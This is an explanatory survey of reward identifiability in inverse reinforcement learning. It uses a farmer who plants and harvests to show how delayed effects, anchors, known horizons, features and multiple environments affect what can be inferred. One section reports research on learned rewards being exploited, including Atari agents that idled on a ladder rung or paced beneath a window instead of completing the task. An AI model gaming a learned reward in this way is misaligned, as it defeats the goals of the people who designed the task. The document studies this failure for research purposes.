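Most practical methods describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the farmer planted or whether there was a harvest. They then look for weights under which the predicted feature expectations (the expected discounted totals of the features) match the expert's. Matching them is enough for imitation because, as Abbeel and Ng showed and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restates, two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under any reward that is linear in those features.

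Matching the totals does not reveal the weights if one feature always follows another after a fixed delay. Suppose that a late feature occurs exactly k steps after each occurrence of an early one, and never otherwise. Its discounted total is then γᵏ times the early feature's total on every trajectory, under every policy. If μ is the early feature's expectation, the two features together contribute

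w_early μ + w_late γᵏ μ = (w_early + γᵏ w_late) μ

to the value of a policy. Only the sum in brackets affects behaviour, so only the sum is identifiable. Statisticians call such features collinear. In the field example, k = 2 and the expectations are 0.599 for planting and 0.485 for the harvest.

More data do not reveal how the reward is split between planting and harvest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a standard method with linear rewards, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of trajectories n grows. But they measure this error using the curvature of the method's loss function, and the loss does not change when reward shifts between planting and harvest in the way that leaves their sum fixed. Their guarantee therefore covers the sum but not the split.

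An algorithm may still return a definite split of the reward between planting and the harvest, because many programs are designed to favour small weights. With each feature counted as 0 or 1, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights gives 4.9 to planting and 4.0 to the harvest. The exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights gives 8.1 to planting and nothing to the harvest. Favouring small weights looks neutral, but discounting biases it towards the act over its consequence, because the harvest needs a weight of 10 to explain the same choice that planting explains with 8.1.

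### What breaks the tie

To separate the weights, the observer needs choices in which the act brings different amounts of the later effect. For example, if the farmer sometimes decides about a field with a two-step delay and sometimes about one with a three-step delay, the observer learns both w_plant + 0.81 w_harvest = 8.1 and w_plant + 0.729 w_harvest = 7.29. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.081 w_harvest = 0.81, so the harvest is worth 10 and planting itself is worth nothing.

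Varying delays help the observer only if the farmer knows the delay when choosing. If crops ripen after two or three steps at random, and the farmer can't predict which, the farmer responds only to the average discount. The observer again gets one equation for two unknowns, even though the recorded delays vary.

Even foreseeable variation may provide little information about the reward. The harvest weight is a difference in log-odds divided by 0.081, so any error in that difference produces an error about twelve times as large in the weight. To estimate the harvest weight with a standard error of 1, an observer would need roughly 1,300 decisions about each kind of field.

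The risk that an action fails is often more informative than a longer delay. Suppose the farmer knows which fields lie in a hail belt, where half of all plantings die. In those fields the observer learns w_plant + 0.405 w_harvest, which differs much more from the original sum, so about 270 decisions of each kind give the same precision. A milder risk, such as a 10 per cent chance of losing the crop, would be no more informative than one more step of delay, because with γ = 0.9 both lower the value of planting by the same amount. As before, the farmer must be able to tell the risky fields from the safe ones.

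The strongest evidence comes from situations where the expert can get the effect without performing the action. Suppose the farmer can pay a contractor a fee of 1 to do the planting and still keep the harvest. A farmer who plants for the harvest values this option at 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 and takes it about 18 per cent of the time. A farmer who enjoys planting and does not care about the harvest values it at −1 and would take it about once in 15,000 seasons. A few dozen seasons would probably be enough to tell which reward the farmer has, as long as the observer is right that the fee is the only other thing the farmer cares about.

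Each of these tests relies on variation that the expert happens to encounter. Without that variation, the observer can assume something about the reward or watch the expert in another environment. Later sections cover both options.

### Means and ends

The two farmers illustrate an old distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

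In an MDP, an end has a reward of its own, while a mere means has no reward but a high value because of what follows it. As long as the means always leads to the end in the same way, the expert behaves identically whichever of the two carries the reward. The distinction matters when the link between them changes, as in the longer season.

Mistaking a means for an end does little harm when the learned reward differs from the true one by potential shaping, which adds reward when an agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The added reward can then guide the agent towards the goal. Marklund and colleagues study a different mistake, which they call conflation. A learned reward conflates the reward r and the value V if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals (1 − β)r + βV for some β above 0. The agent then gets reward for being in a promising state and doesn't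 lose it on leaving, so it can collect that reward repeatedly.

They give a three-state example of how bad the result can be. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, which it can leave only with a small probability ε per step. It then passes through an intermediate state with reward −1 and reaches a goal with reward M, before returning to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the intermediate state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps heading for the goal receives an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

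Suppose the learned reward assigns M/20 = 5 to the intermediate state, whose true reward is −1. Under the learned reward, staying there yields 5 per step, while heading for the goal yields about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat.

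They also show how a common method of learning rewards from comparisons can produce the mistake. People see two short clips that start in the same state and pick the better one. The method assumes that they judge each clip by the rewards it contains, but they may judge it partly by where it leads. If they do, and the clips are one step long and link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The previous section's result that comparisons between fragments can determine the whole reward therefore requires people to ignore where each fragment leads. A farmer, for example, would have to judge a day's planting without considering the crop it will produce.

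This has been observed in video games. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people's preferences and demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of catching the suspect, although Marklund and colleagues think that a separate error, rewarding near misses, played a part. These rewards were not learned from behaviour alone, so the games are evidence about reward learning in general more than about IRL. But the same mechanism caused two steps in Growing to be rewarded twice.

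Engineers sometimes deliberately reward steps towards a goal. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a surgical robot that is ultimately judged by the size of the scar but learns more easily if each stitch is rewarded. The method finds sub-goals in demonstrations and records in the state which ones have been reached, so that the reward can depend on progress through the task. In a simulated parking task with five demonstrations, it reached a 93 per cent success rate after 1,250 practice episodes, against 60 per cent for the baseline. In a simple maze with only one route, the extra sub-goals slowed learning. The experiments measured how well the rewards taught the task, not whether a demonstrator values the sub-goals for their own sake.

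### Inferring what clinicians want

Medical treatments often target an intermediate measure in order to improve a later outcome. In sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, clinicians give vasopressors to raise blood pressure, mainly because higher blood pressure helps the patient survive. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) used IRL to investigate what clinicians are optimising when they give these drugs, and whether their true goals match their stated ones. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) names sepsis and mechanical ventilation as areas where researchers have modelled clinicians' decisions with IRL.

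An inferred reward cannot include an expert's end goals if the chosen features leave them out. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a study of how clinicians wean patients off ventilators. The study's reward had seven adjustable constants and three parts, which covered vital signs, time on the ventilator and time off it. It had no part for survival, so any weight that clinicians gave to survival had to show up in the terms for things that lead to it, just as planting is assigned the full 8.1 if a model has no feature for the harvest.

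Designers who set the reward by hand can include both intermediate markers and the final outcome. *medDreamer* (2025), a system for recommending treatments, rewards changes in an organ-failure score and in blood lactate during treatment, then adds a final reward or penalty depending on whether the patient survives. Clinicians set the sizes of these rewards. An observer of clinicians' behaviour would have to infer the same sizes from cases in which changes in the markers don't match survival. Some patients do die after their markers improve, but these cases help only to the extent that clinicians can foresee them and treat those patients differently.

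A new drug that raised blood pressure without saving lives would score well under a reward based on blood pressure itself. Records of treatment with the old drugs might fit that reward just as well as one based on survival.

### Long-term plans

When delays are fixed, competing explanations of where the reward lies fit the expert's behaviour equally well. Long delays can make the reward hard to infer even when the evidence could in principle distinguish between these explanations. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) discusses this problem as one of several ways in which a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to badly wrong conclusions about their values.

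The available data are part of the problem. An observer trying to understand a long-term plan would ideally follow one person for a long time, but most records are short snapshots of many people. Snapshots in spring and autumn might show that 60 per cent of farmers plant and 60 per cent harvest, without showing that they are the same farmers. Longer records can have systematic gaps. For example, a website may log a student reading course notes every day but not record the exam, or the internship that the exam led to. An observer who had the person's entire policy would not have this missing-data problem, but the tie between features at a fixed delay would remain.

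The wrong explanation may also predict almost as well as the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors in its account of how the task leads to the goal may push its accuracy below 99 per cent. An algorithm that selects the most accurate model would then choose the one with the wrong values.

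Scoring models by the probability they give to each action makes the right model less likely to lose to a wrong one, but it can still lose. Suppose the enjoyment model gives a probability of 0.999 to the observed action on each boring day and 0.01 to the one on day 100. The right model, which includes the goal, gets a better total score only if it gives the observed actions a probability above about 0.954 per day on average. This threshold rises with the length of the plan, reaching about 0.976 for a 200-day plan with one revealing day at the end.

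Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more clues than this. Someone studying for an exam studies differently from someone who enjoys the subject, so a model that understood the goal would also predict the details better. They find this reasonable, but they point to language modelling, where linguists expected models built on the tree structure of sentences to predict best, and simpler models of word sequences did better. The analogy shows that a model closer to the real mechanism can make worse predictions. How often this happens when inferring rewards has to be tested empirically.

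*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes on theoretical grounds that very mild errors in the model of the expert can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Delayed effects are one way this can happen. In the comparison of two-step and three-step fields, an error of 0.1 in the modelled difference in log-odds would put the estimate for the harvest off by about 1.2, and more data would not correct it.

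The mistake becomes visible when the person can reach the goal without the boring task, because the enjoyment model predicts that they will do the task anyway. Offering such a short-cut therefore tests whether someone wants a thing as a means or as an end, and this test works in the example of the farmer and the contractor.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that even this test always reveals what a person values. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. Since Bob smokes across a wide range of circumstances, an observer would conclude that he values smoking for its own sake. People who know about addiction may disagree, but they are using knowledge from outside the record of Bob's choices.

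## Which assumptions about the reward make it identifiable?

Knowledge from outside the record, like the knowledge of addiction that helps people understand Bob, can also take the form of an assumption about the reward. By Theorem 1, every reward that explains a soft-optimal expert's behaviour has the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s'),

where v can be any function of the state. An assumption makes the reward identifiable if it rules out every v but one, or leaves only functions whose rewards differ by a constant. Researchers have worked out in detail when four assumptions do this.

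### The reward depends on the state alone

Suppose the expert cares only about which states occur, so that no action is pleasant or costly in itself. Then r(s,a) is the same for every action in a state. Writing out the formula for two actions a and b and subtracting gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ Σ [p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,b)] v(s').

The observer knows the left side, so each choice provides a comparison between the values of the states it can lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these comparisons determine v up to a constant. Equivalently, constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action, in every state. In matrix terms, the kernels of the matrices of differences p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,b) must have only constant vectors in common, where the kernel of a matrix is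 the set of vectors that it maps to zero.

A state-only reward cannot be attached to the act of taking the wage, so in the field example we let the wage arrive one step later, in a state called Paid. A reward of 7.7/0.9 = 8.56 there leaves the choice in Field unchanged. The assumption rules out the farmer who plants because they enjoy planting. But the choice in Field only shows how Growing compares with Paid. An observer who knows the wage can work out that Growing has a value of 9, but this fits both a farmer who wants a harvest worth 10 and a farmer who has no use for the crop but likes looking at a green field, which gives a reward of 9 in Growing.

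The waiting period causes this ambiguity. Growing leads only to Harvest, and Harvest follows only from Growing, so the farmer never chooses between Harvest and anything else. We can therefore add any number c to the reward in Growing and subtract c/γ from the reward in Harvest without changing the value of planting.

A decision during the wait can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the farmer in Growing can sell the young crop, as in the previous section, and is paid one step later in a state called Sold, whose reward is 8.5/0.9 = 9.44. The farmer waits with probability 0.622 (log-odds of 0.5), so Harvest must be worth 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 more than Sold, which makes it worth 10. The share of plantings, 0.696, then determines that the reward in Growing is zero.

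Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a condition that one can check on a diagram of the environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. If all states are linked, the environment is *decomposable*, and they concluded that a state-only reward can then be recovered up to a constant.

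*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives simple environments that fail the condition. In one, the agent can only alternate between two states. In another, the agent moves on a grid coloured like a chessboard, and every move goes to a cell of the opposite colour. From any cell, the possible next cells all have the same colour, so no black cell is linked to a white one. Letting the agent stand still would link them, because a white cell could then lead to itself or to a black neighbour.

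Cao and colleagues point out that the condition leaves the role of the choice of action unclear. For example, in an environment with only one action, which leads at random to any state, all the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so the observer learns nothing about the reward. Their corrected version also requires either that every action has only one possible result, or that each state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. In such environments, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

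The hail example fails this requirement. The farmer has two actions in Field but three possible next states: Paid, Growing and a ruined field. The observer can compare Paid with the average of Growing and the ruined field, but cannot value Growing or the ruined field separately.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds cases where the original condition holds but the algorithm does not recover the reward up to a constant. It proposes instead that the matrix P − I, where P contains the transition probabilities between states, should have rank one less than the number of states. This condition is not enough in general, because the two-state cycle satisfies it and we can still move reward from one of its states to the other.

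Behaviour can sometimes refute the state-only assumption. If the farmer can plant by hand or by tractor, and both lead to Growing, a state-only reward implies that the farmer uses each method equally often. Any other split shows that the farmer cares about the method. Cao and colleagues analyse a continuous case where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the reward is quadratic. If the size of the noise is fixed, their formula implies that a state-only reward can explain only an expert who cancels the influence of the current state in a single step. Such a reward penalises no action, so the expert has no reason to approach the best state gradually. A driver who brakes gently therefore has a reward that depends on the action.

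### One action in each state has a known reward

Econometricians usually rely on an anchor action, whose reward they assume is known in every state. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that an anchor determines the rewards of all the other actions. In Kang's example, Rust's bus engines, the anchor is engine replacement, and its cost is specified as part of the model.

Kang's version of the proof shows how to calculate the reward. Call the anchor a₀ and its known reward r₀(s). The soft-optimal rule says that Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s), while the definition of Q says that Q(s,a₀) is r₀(s) plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting these equal gives

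V(s) = r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a₀) V(s').

Only V is unknown in this equation. The equation has exactly one solution, because applying the right side to two candidate functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. The observer then calculates Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action, and from that r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'). The minus sign in front of log π(a₀|s) is intuitive, since the less often the expert chooses a₀, whose reward is known, the more the alternatives must be worth.

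In the version where the wage is paid immediately, suppose a dealer will buy the young crop for 8.5 or the unharvested ripe crop for 9.5. Either sale ends the process, as does the wage. Each state now has an anchor that ends the process, so V is the anchor's reward minus the logarithm of its share.

| State | Anchor and its reward | Share choosing the anchor | V | Other action | Its Q | Its reward |
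|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Sell ripe crop, 9.5 | 0.378 | 10.47 | Harvest | 10.00 | 10 |
| Growing | Sell young crop, 8.5 | 0.284 | 9.76 | Wait | 9.43 | 9.43 − 0.9 × 10.47 = 0 |
| Field | Take wage, 7.7 | 0.253 | 9.08 | Plant | 8.78 | 8.78 − 0.9 × 9.76 = 0 |

The observer recovers the true reward exactly, and has not had to assume that planting brings no pleasure.

If the assumed reward of an anchor is wrong, the calculation returns a shaped reward. If e(s) is the resulting error in V(s), the recovered reward is r(s,a) + e(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) e(s'). This is potential shaping with Φ = −e, so the fit is still perfect and more data from the same environment cannot reveal the mistake. For example, if the observer thinks that selling the ripe crop is worth 4.5 to the farmer when it is really worth 9.5, the estimate of V(Harvest) is 5 too low. The harvest then appears to be worth only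 5, and waiting appears to bring a reward of 4.5.

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which choices the model can represent, but wrong anchors can still make the recovered rewards misleading. If an analyst set all three anchors in the table to zero for convenience, the harvest would come out at 0.5, waiting at 0.05 and planting at −0.05. The farmer would seem to dislike planting slightly, only because the farmer's alternatives have different rewards in different states. In a process that never ends, getting every anchor wrong by the same amount is harmless, because it just adds that amount to every reward. A later section covers how anchors affect predictions in new environments.

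Waiting is a bigger problem. In the original field example, Growing and Harvest each have only one action, so the anchor in each state must be that action. To know its reward, the observer must already know what growing and harvesting are worth. If we set these rewards to 0 and 10, the inferred reward for planting is 0, but if we set both to 0, it is 8.1. The theorem holds in both cases, but the observer has had to assume what they wanted to find out.

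A useful anchor should also be an action that the expert takes reasonably often. If the option of abandoning the ripe crop for nothing replaced the dealer's 9.5, the farmer would take it about once in 22,000 harvests. An observer with a thousand seasons of data would probably never see this, and could put only a rough lower limit on the value of the harvest. The anchor's reward must also be known on the scale where λ = 1. Knowing that the wage is £100 is not enough, because it doesn't show how £100 compares with the noise in the farmer's choices.

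### The reward is constant and the end is known

Suppose the farmer rents the field, and both the farmer and the observer know when the lease ends. With fewer than three steps left, there is no time to plant, wait and harvest. A farmer who wants the harvest would then plant only about once in 2,200 decisions, while a farmer who enjoys planting would still plant 60 per cent of the time. A farmer who likes a green field would stop planting only at the last step.

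More generally, let planting bring a reward of x, Growing g, Harvest h and the wage w. The log-odds of planting depend on how many steps are left:

- one step: x − w
- two steps: x + 0.9g − w
- three steps or more: x + 0.9g + 0.81h − w

For the original farmer these are −7.7, −7.7 and 0.4. Going from one step to two changes nothing, so g = 0. Going from two to three adds 8.1, so h = 8.1/0.81 = 10. The observer can find g and h without knowing the wage. The farmer's behaviour determines only the difference between x and w, because the farmer never returns to Field and adding the same amount to both options there doesn't affect the choice.

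This works because the lease can end before an action takes effect. An expert with an unlimited future behaves the same way every time they enter a state. When the end is near, the policy changes while the reward stays the same, so each extra step provides new equations for the same unknowns.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result about when the behaviour of soft-optimal experts identifies the reward in environments without chance. They call a model *weakly identifiable* if behaviour determines the returns of whole trajectories that start in the same state, up to a constant, and *strongly identifiable* if it determines every r(s,a) up to a constant. In these environments, a model with one starting state is always weakly identifiable, which agrees with the comparison of whole seasons in the previous section.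 They then examined when returns are enough to determine individual rewards.

When the expert can get from any state-action pair to any other, the reward is strongly identifiable for a long enough horizon if and only if there is some number of steps, T₀, after which the expert could be at any pair. A horizon of 2T₀ is sufficient. An equivalent condition is that the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single state where the expert can stay put makes the environment aperiodic, because it creates a cycle of length 1.

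Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with chance and to any known terminal reward, meaning a reward for the state in which the process stops. Their proof starts at the last step. If the terminal reward is zero, then

r(s,a) = log π_last(a|s) + v(s),

where v(s) is the value of state s with one step left. The last step therefore determines the reward except for one unknown number per state, and earlier steps have to supply those numbers. Take a path without chance or discounting. Substituting this r into the previous section's identity for whole trajectories gives

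V₀(s₀) = Σ v(s_t) + Σ [log π_last(a_t|s_t) − log π_t(a_t|s_t)].

The observer knows the second sum. V₀(s₀) is the same for every path that starts at s₀, so it cancels when we compare two such paths. The only unknowns left in the resulting equation are v at the states the paths visit.

Cao and colleagues illustrate this with three states. A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The expert can therefore go round a cycle of length 2, from A to B and back, or one of length 3, through C and B. Starting from A with a horizon of seven steps, we can compare these paths:

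| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Subtracting the top row from the middle row gives v(B) − v(C), and subtracting it from the bottom row gives v(A) + v(B) − 2v(C). Subtracting the first result from the second gives v(A) − v(C). So v is known up to a constant, and the formula for the last step then gives the reward up to a constant.

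The general theorem has two conditions. *Full access* requires that, with one step left, the expert could be in any state. *Full action-rank* requires enough variety among the paths, measured by a table with one row for each possible sequence of actions. Each row lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and the table's rank must equal the number of states. Given full access, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when full action-rank holds. In a deterministic environment, both conditions hold if two cycles through the starting state have lengths R and R' with no common factor greater than 1, and the horizon is at least d + RR', where d is the number of steps within which the expert can reach every state. In the three-state example, d = 1 and the cycles have lengths 2 and 3, so any horizon of at least 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 is sufficient.

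Knowing when the task ends is not enough to identify the reward if the expert cannot alter the timing. Suppose a farmer sows wheat or barley every spring, harvests it every autumn, and cannot skip a season. We can add c to every spring reward and subtract c/γ from every autumn reward, so that the two changes cancel after discounting. If the lease ends after a spring, the last c is not cancelled, but the farmer gets it with either crop, so it doesn't affect the choice. Cao and colleagues use the same construction for any periodic environment, where the states fall into groups that the expert visits in a fixed order. Every path of a given length then visits each group the same number of times, so comparing paths cannot reveal a shift of reward between the groups.

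Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to know what mice value in a maze containing cheese, traps and the scent of other mice should give the mice the option of staying still. But their theorem about returns covers only mazes in which chance plays no part. They describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. The expert cannot influence where they go, so they choose actions at random, as they would if all states were worth the same.

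A wrong assumption about the terminal reward can also mislead the observer. Suppose the landlord pays a departing tenant the full value of 9 for a young crop. A farmer who wants only the harvest would then plant 60 per cent of the time even at the last step. An observer who did not know about the payment would assume a terminal reward of zero and conclude that the farmer enjoys planting. Mistaking the end of the record for the end of the lease is equally misleading, because a farmer who expects to stay for years will keep planting on the last recorded day.

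The reward must also stay constant over time, because potential shaping becomes undetectable again if the reward can vary from step to step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this requirement by looking for a reward that explains the behaviour with as few changes over time as possible. Its algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it. The paper proves that this finds the smallest possible number of changes, although several rewards may achieve it.

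The paper's experiments suggest how much data such methods can need. They used a grid of 25 cells, a horizon of 50 steps and rewards that changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. It also found all five from 8 million trajectories, but an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. The observer has to estimate a separate policy for each step, and even a large number of trajectories may contain few visits to a given state at a given time. Finding changes takes more data than comparing two particular farmers near the end of a lease, where a handful of decisions would often be enough.

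### The reward is a weighted sum of known features

Even if we assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the weights can remain ambiguous, as when planting and harvest always occur together. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) provides a test that detects this ambiguity in any environment with finitely many states and a finite horizon.

For λ = 1, each action in each state that the expert can reach at time t gives an equation,

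r(s,a) − v_t(s) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v_{t+1}(s') = log π_t(a|s),

where v after the last step is zero. The unknowns are the rewards and the values v_t(s). To find out which changes in them would go unnoticed, replace the right side of every equation with zero and solve. The reward parts of the solutions form a set K, which contains every change of reward that leaves behaviour the same. K always includes the constant rewards. If it contains nothing else, it has dimension one, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

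The test's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Checking Cao and colleagues' action-rank condition directly takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon, because it requires listing every sequence of actions. K depends on the environment but not on the observed choices, so a researcher can run the test before collecting any data and redesign the experiment if the test fails.

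Features restrict the reward to r = Fw, where F has one column per feature and w contains the weights. A change of reward can then go undetected only if it lies both in K and in the span of the columns of F. If zero is the only such change, the observer can recover the reward exactly, with no unknown constant. Recovering the weights as well requires that no feature is a combination of the others. In the field example with one feature for planting and one for harvest, lowering the planting weight by 0.81 and raising the harvest weight by 1 produces an undetectable change, so the observer cannot recover the reward exactly. If the farmer instead cares only about money, with 7.7 units for the wage and 10 for the harvest, the single weight must satisfy w × (8.1 − 7.7) = 0.4, so w = 1.

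Shehab and colleagues tried the test on grids of 25 cells with a horizon of 15 steps. Moves succeeded 90 per cent of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place. In an open grid, the reward was identifiable up to a constant from any starting cell. The reward was not identifiable if the agent could never remain in the same cell, as we would expect from the chessboard colouring. Nor was it identifiable in a grid where a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left column before it could turn. The unidentifiable part of the reward lay along that column, which is like Growing in the field example because the agent has to pass through it and has no decision to make there.

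They then assumed that the reward depended on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. This made the reward in the grid with the wall identifiable for all four placements shown, exactly in three and up to a constant in the other. The assumption helps because a weight on distance affects the reward across the whole grid. Changing the reward in the column would therefore also change it in the open part, where the observer could detect the difference from the agent's choices.

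Passing the test means that only one reward in the chosen family fits. The true reward may still lie outside that family. If the farmer in the money example enjoys planting, the model still returns a weight of 1 and fits perfectly. In larger problems, a rich record may contradict every reward in the family, and the observer would then know that something is wrong. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* tries to avoid choosing features in advance by looking for the fewest that could explain a reward that varies over time. In a simulation with two true features, the method recovered both well after its estimates were aligned with the true features for comparison. The alignment was necessary because many sets of features can describe the same rewards.

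### Which assumption suits delayed effects?

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is hard to defend when the action itself takes effort or causes pain, as planting and medical treatment often do. The assumption makes most sense when actions take little effort and the outcome is what matters, as in moving pieces in a game. Even then, if the expert is forced to wait, their behaviour doesn't reveal which of the states along the way carries the reward.

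Anchors are more believable where the expert can leave at any time for a known payment. Someone who owns a shop may be able to sell it in any month, and the analyst can use the offers to value keeping it. A patient halfway through a treatment that cannot be stopped has no such option, and neither does the farmer in Growing. For those states, the analyst has to take the value of the delayed effect from another source, perhaps a market price for the crop. This can be sensible, since prices are easier to check than how much someone enjoys planting, but the price then supplies information that the expert's behaviour cannot.

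The choice of features raises a similar difficulty, because the observer must decide whether to include a feature for the act, the effect or both. If the model includes only one, its weight is identifiable because the observer has already decided where the reward lies. Neither weight is identifiable if the model includes both and the delay between act and effect is fixed.

For delayed effects, the most promising assumption is a known end date, such as the end of a lease, a retirement or the end of a course, because the expert's choices as it approaches can show whether the later effect matters to them. This evidence depends on people looking ahead to the end and keeping the same preferences as it approaches. A farmer who keeps planting in the final season of a lease may love planting, or may not have thought about the date.

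## What is gained by watching the expert in several environments?

An observer can watch the expert pursue the same reward in more than one environment instead of making assumptions about the reward. If the future counts for less or becomes less certain, an action's consequences contribute less to its value, while its immediate reward stays the same. The change in the expert's choices then shows how much of the value came from the immediate reward and how much from the consequences.

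### The field with three discount factors

Suppose the observer knows that the wage is worth 7.7 and wants to find the reward p for planting, g for Growing and h for Harvest. The log-odds of planting are

p − 7.7 + γg + γ²h.

Watching one farmer gives the observer one equation in three unknowns. A farmer with another discount factor gives a different equation, because γ changes the weights on g and h, so the observer needs three different known discount factors. These can come from three farmers with the same tastes, or from one farmer watched under three different known risks of losing the field. For example, a farmer with γ = 0.9 who has a 5 in 9 chance of keeping the field at each step behaves as if γ were 0.5. The next section covers whether the observer can infer the discount factors too.

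With the original rewards, the log-odds are −5.2 at γ = 0.5, −2.8 at γ = 0.7 and 0.4 at γ = 0.9. Adding back the wage gives 2.5, 4.9 and 8.1 for the value of planting. Dividing the differences between neighbouring values by 0.2 gives

- g + 1.2h = (4.9 − 2.5)/0.2 = 12
- g + 1.6h = (8.1 − 4.9)/0.2 = 16

so 0.4h = 4. The harvest is worth 10, and g and p are both zero.

Two discount factors would not have been enough to identify the rewards. Consider a second farmer who dislikes planting (p = −4.5), likes looking at a green field (g = 14) and has no use for the crop (h = 0). Both this farmer and the original one value planting at 2.5 when γ = 0.5 and at 8.1 when γ = 0.9. They differ at γ = 0.7, where the second farmer values planting at 5.3 and the original farmer values it at 4.9.

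### Two environments in general

Cao and colleagues prove a general result about two soft-optimal experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factors, their transition probabilities or both. Write γ, p, π and v for the first expert's discount factor, transition probabilities, policy and value function, and put a tilde on the second expert's. By Theorem 1, the shared reward satisfies

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s')

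and also the same equation with tildes. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

log π(a|s) − log π̃(a|s) = [ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s'|s,a) ṽ(s')] − [v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s')].

The two value functions on the right are the only quantities the observer doesn't know. There are |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, so with more than two actions there are more equations than unknowns, though some equations may be redundant.

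To see what remains ambiguous, suppose we can add w to v and w̃ to ṽ without disturbing any of these equations. Then

w(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s') for every s and a.

The left side of the equation is a potential shaping in the first environment, and the right side is one in the second. A change of reward therefore leaves both policies unchanged only if it is a shaping in both environments. Constant functions always satisfy the equation. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution has a constant w or a constant w̃. They prove (Theorem 2) that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, provided that some single reward is consistent with both. If there is no such reward, the data refute the assumption that the experts share one.

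They illustrate the theorem with ten states, five actions, and randomly generated rewards and transition probabilities. Given the exact policy for γ = 0.95, their program started from six random points and each time found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was not the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant from every starting point, apart from small numerical errors.

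### A test for identifiability

It is hard to check directly that an equation has no unwanted solutions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a calculation. Let P_a be the first environment's transition table for action a, and P̃_a the second's. For each action, write the blocks

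I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a

side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, which is its number of independent rows, equals 2|S| − 1. For three experts the corresponding matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1. Like Shehab and colleagues' test in the previous section, this one doesn't use the observed choices, so a researcher can run it before collecting any data.

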